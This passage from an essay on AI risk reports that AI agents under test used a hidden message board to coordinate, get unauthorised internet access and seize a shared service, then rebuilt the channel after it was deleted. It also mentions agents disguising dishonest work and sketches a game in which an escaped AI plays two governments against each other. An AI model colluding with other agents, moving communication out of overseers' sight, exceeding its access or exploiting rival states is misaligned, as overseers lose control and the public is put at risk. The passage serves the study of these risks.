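The July agents were taking a test, but agents had started leaving notes earlier, in training, where the incentives were real in that success could change the model. OpenAI traces the first request to 12 May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from this early board to help get unauthorised access to the internet.

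The research model behind most of the July attack was trained while the board was available. If agents that used the board completed more tasks, training would have rewarded them for seeking help from other agents, even though nobody intended it to. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Neither fact proves that training caused the attack, and METR did not investigate whether it did.

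OpenAI shut down the shared service on 5 July after finding that agents had taken control of it. According to METR, the company then switched to a fresh copy without the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages by a different method. Deleting the message board had not removed the agents' reasons for building one, or whatever they had learned about how to do it. A home state that recaptured its AI's servers and erased the AI's plans could face the same problem if it ran the same model again.

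Military training could teach an AI to mislead people if developers rewarded it for winning simulated wars and it won more often by misleading its opponents. Rewarding it only for honest victories would help if developers could tell when it was being honest. The Hugging Face attack suggests this may be difficult, because the agents put so much effort into making dishonest work look legitimate.

### Testing an AI with two governments to choose from

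Payne's games and those in *GT-HarmBench* each have only two players, so no player can choose between allies. Payne leaves crises with more parties to future work. In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray their allies. Cicero shows that an AI can manage shifting alliances, but Diplomacy players all expect betrayal and cannot copy themselves or delete one another.

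A closer test would use three language models, two as the states and one as the escaped AI. Each state could offer the AI computing power, threaten it, or propose to the other state that they attack it together. Researchers could change one condition at a time. They might compare an AI that expects its home state to delete it with one that has been credibly promised amnesty, or see whether the AI keeps an agreement with one state after the other makes a better offer. They could also make the AI stronger during the game to find out when the states stop competing for its help and unite against it.

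Even this would be role-play. A model playing an escaped AI loses nothing if the home state deletes its character, and the models playing the states have no countries to protect. Researchers could give the game real consequences by training the AI on the results. But if playing the states against each other were a good way to win, the training would teach the AI to do it.
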